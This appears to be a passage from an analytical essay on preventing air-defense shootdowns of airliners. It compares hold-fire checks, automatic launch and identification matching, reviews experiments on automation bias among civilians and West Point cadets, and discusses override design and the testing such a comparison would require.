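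| Hold-fire check | Possibly saved. Assumes it blocks fire on a climbing track with a Mode III code, and that the captain does not override it. | Possibly saved. Assumes it blocks fire at airline heights and speeds, and that nobody disables it to hit military transports. | Probably saved. Assumes it locks the launcher without an order, and that there was no order, as Iran says. | Possibly saved. Assumes it blocks fire near an airport with a flight on approach. A lock that headquarters could release would have failed. |

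Automatic launch would not clearly have saved any of the four airliners, because it gives the system no new information about the target. The outcome depends on the rule someone wrote beforehand. For the Tor-M1, the launcher that hit PS752, Bode and Watts cite two conflicting descriptions. According to one, automatic mode targets every object that does not identify itself as a friend. No airliner can do this, so every airliner within range that night would have been a target. According to the other, the software would not have mistaken an airliner for a cruise missile.

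Matching gives crews the information they lacked in these shootdowns, but only if someone is willing to share it. Iran and the United States were very unlikely to connect their networks in 1988, and the launcher that shot down MH17 was in Ukraine secretly. Matching is far more practical when a country is defending its own airports, as Iran and Russia were.

A lock that stops a launcher from firing without an order is perhaps the simplest entry in the table, and may be the surest. Iran already prohibited operators from firing without an order, and a lock would have enforced that rule. It would not have prevented the shootdown near Grozny if a general gave the order, as the leaked documents say. It would also leave a launcher useless when an enemy cuts its communications.

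More time alone would probably not have helped much. ARI proposes that US law guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, a figure based partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers can take over from an automated car. But the operator who shot down PS752 had 43 seconds, the Pantsir captain near Grozny apparently had at least 90, and Captain Rogers had more than three minutes. They had too little reliable information, and a five-second minimum would not have given them more.

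### Do people take good advice from machines?

An advisory classifier helps only if crews follow its correct advice and question its errors. Crews can trust it too much (automation bias), as a Patriot crew may have done in 2003, or reject it even when it is more reliable than they are (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and several US allies. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

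In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished testing and training, and whether its advice was correct. In the control rounds, participants received no advice.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting advice from an AI. The rate rose to 25 percent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn AI's limits as they gain more knowledge.

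Their curve measures how much people relied on the advice, not how often they were wrong to do so. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so changing an answer could be a mistake or an improvement. The top of the curve is also based on little data, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

Participants who were worse at the task changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Participants were most willing to follow a fully trained human analyst, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

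#### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

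| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all the rounds counted, whether the advice was right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public an 18.2 percent chance, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

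Kahn and her co-authors conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The second conclusion is doubtful. They write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals are about what one would expect without that restriction. Each person had five easier rounds and a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice in each:

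Public: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

Cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

If the totals include advice that agreed with a person's first answer, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice were already right and had nothing to change.

A rough correction gives a very different result. If half the advice was correct and first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, the cadets would have received correct advice in about 258 rounds, including about 59 in which their first answer was wrong. They changed their answer in 29 of those 59, or roughly half. The public would have received correct advice after a wrong first answer in about 382 rounds, and changed its answer in 78, or a fifth. On these numbers, the cadets were also much better at taking good advice, although the real first answers were probably less accurate than this assumes, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

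The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. But the cadets were also much better at the task from the start, while the public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but not for every way American cadets in 2025 might differ from young people in nine countries in 2022. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 rounds in which wrong advice misled them.

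#### From a survey to a missile crew

The survey participants were under some time pressure, but they weren't in danger, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also worked alone, while a missile crew hears other people's reports and may have waited for hours with nothing to do. Because of these differences, the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a crew would follow bad advice.

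The experiment differs from a control room in other ways that may matter as much. Participants had to choose between a friendly and an enemy military aircraft, and could not answer "airliner" or wait for more evidence. They also formed an opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label as soon as the track appears. Someone who has already formed an opinion may find it easier to reject a wrong label.

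The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, and a military system with that error rate would not enter service. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A classifier that rarely failed might therefore mislead a crew more easily when it did.

The experiments are more useful for showing what changes how much people rely on advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while young civilians did so about equally often for both. Trained people may therefore adjust their trust if someone tells them how reliable a system is. The crew of the *Gettysburg* needed that information about the ship's faulty IFF in 2024.

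Cadets are not yet operators, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers. The simulator tests of Patriot officers at Fort Bliss in the 1990s used trained crews, but they varied the order of information rather than the quality of a machine's advice. A more informative trial would give serving crews a classifier that is usually very accurate and have it misidentify an airliner late in a long shift.

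### Letting software say no

A hold-fire check avoids part of this problem because it can block a launch even if the crew is not persuaded. It cannot launch a missile, so it can't cause a false alarm by itself, but it can block a launch at a real attacker.

Suppose a crew has decided to fire. Let p be the probability that the target is an attacker, s the share of mistaken launches that the check stops, and m the share of justified launches that it stops by mistake. With F and M again standing for the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss, the check does more good than harm when:

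(1 − p) × s × F > p × m × M

In an invented example, the check stops 90 percent of mistaken launches and 1 percent of justified ones, and a mistaken launch does as much harm as stopping a justified one. If one launch in ten would be a mistake, the harm prevented is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the harm caused is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the check does ten times as much good as harm. If only one launch in a thousand would be a mistake, the harm prevented falls to 0.0009 and the harm caused rises to about 0.01, so the check does about eleven times as much harm as good.

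A check is therefore most useful near an open airport and least useful during a missile raid in airspace with no airliners. A commander could switch it off, but only after making sure that the airliners had gone.

#### Enemies who imitate airliners

The calculation changes if the enemy learns what the check tests for. If a Mode III code and a steady climb are enough to block a launch, an attacker can send the code and climb steadily. Suppose this raises the share of justified launches blocked in the first example from 1 to 50 percent. The harm from blocking them becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, five times the benefit.

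The laws of war forbid attackers to pose as civilians, but the ban offers little protection. Lewis notes that Iraqi forces misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent in 2003. Admiral Crowe similarly argued, in the case of Iran Air 655, that an attacker might fly in a civil corridor.

A check should therefore rely on evidence that is hard to fake. An attacker can copy a transponder code much more easily than a whole flight, with a filed plan, a takeoff that controllers watched and an unbroken radar track since then. Iran had this evidence for PS752 because the plane had taken off from Tehran. An American warship's crew in the Gulf could not have trusted such evidence as much for a flight from Iran, because the airport and controllers belonged to the country they feared would attack them. Hold-fire checks are therefore likely to work better for countries defending their own cities than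 for warships off a hostile coast.

#### Who can override it?

A crew convinced it is under attack would probably override an automated hold-fire check if it could. If the check could not be overridden, a software fault could leave a battery defenseless. After White's death, Patriot crews in Iraq were required to get outside permission to fire. That rule was a hold-fire check carried out by people, and it largely ended Patriot's role in the war.

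One compromise is to require a second person for an override, preferably someone at headquarters with a different source of data. Another is to delay the launch instead of forbidding it. A ten-second delay lets a cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second come 2.5 kilometers closer, which is a serious loss for a launcher with a range of 12 kilometers. The delay would have mattered less near Grozny because, if the leaked figures are right, the target was not flying toward the launcher. The crew could have used the time to call the airport.

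A crew might also become less careful because it expects the software check to catch its mistakes. Suppose a force without the check would shoot down 10 harmless aircraft over many years, while crews with the check would try to fire on 20. If the check stops 90 percent of those launches, 2 aircraft are lost instead of 10. But if the check has failed without anyone noticing, all 20 are lost. The check would need regular tests and an obvious warning when it wasn't working.

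### Why large attacks favor automatic launch

The case for automatic launch is mainly about defending against saturation attacks, not protecting airliners. In a saturation attack, so many missiles arrive at once that the crew cannot decide about each in time. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds for each decision, it can deal with 6. The other 14 get through even if the battery has enough interceptors.

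Sometimes a single missile is fast enough to cause the same problem. Lewis gives the example of supersonic missiles that skim the sea. If one appears over the horizon 30 kilometers from a ship and flies at a kilometer a second, the crew has half a minute to detect it, decide whether to fire, and hit it. Even ARI, which wants a guaranteed human decision for autonomous weapons, would exempt defensive systems that must respond too quickly to wait for one.

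A large attack also makes each launch less likely to be a mistake, because many of the radar tracks are missiles. Leaving the system in automatic mode is dangerous when no such attack is under way. Patriot batteries in Iraq were ready for heavy missile fire, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Commanders could reduce this danger by limiting automatic launch to tracks too fast to be airliners. A ballistic missile moving at 1.5 kilometers a second covers 5,400 kilometers an hour, and no airliner now in service comes near 2,000. With a threshold of 2,000 kilometers an hour, the system could still fire automatically on ballistic missiles but not on correctly tracked airliners. It could also still fire on a false track, like the one that may have led to White's death, because a false track can appear to move at any speed.

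The bigger limitation is that many attackers fly no faster than airliners. The *Vincennes* crew feared a fighter flying at about an airliner's speed, the crew near Tehran feared a subsonic cruise missile, and the crew near Grozny feared a drone. A minimum speed for automatic launch would have excluded all three airliners and MH17, but the crews would still have had to decide for themselves whether to fire. A large raid of drones and cruise missiles could also overwhelm crews, and commanders would then be tempted to lower the minimum. That would be much safer with the airspace closed.

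### What a fair comparison would need

Lewis recommends that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. He argues that if the autonomous ones proved safer, the law of war might require armies to use them, since commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Nobody has published the figures needed for that comparison in air defense.

False alarms would be the easier half to measure. A military could connect its software to live radar near busy airports, with no ability to launch missiles, and record every airliner it would have fired on. This would quickly produce a very large number of harmless tracks, but most would be easy to identify, so testers would also have to recreate the conditions in which crews made their mistakes. They could rotate the radar picture by 105 degrees, remove GPS, show old IFF replies or give a departing airliner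 the wrong takeoff time.

Misses are harder to measure because real attacks are rare in most places, and a program that never fired would get a perfect score on a test with no attacks. Testers could use target drones, wartime recordings and simulated raids, including some in which the attacker imitates an airliner.

Crews would then have to judge the same tracks, with and without the software's help, since the software alone is not what most militaries would use. This would take a great deal of work. Suppose crews wrongly fire on 2 in 1,000 difficult but harmless tracks, and crews with the software on 1 in 1,000. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need about:

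(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 tracks

At 20 tracks an hour, each group would need nearly 1,200 hours in a simulator. The calculation also holds only if the tracks are independent, so a few crews repeating the same few scenarios would not be enough.

Real operations could supply many more cases if militaries kept the data, including data from the times a crew suspected an airliner and held fire. Militaries don't always record even the launches. By Riggs's account, the Patriot battalion that shot down White had no working data recorder.
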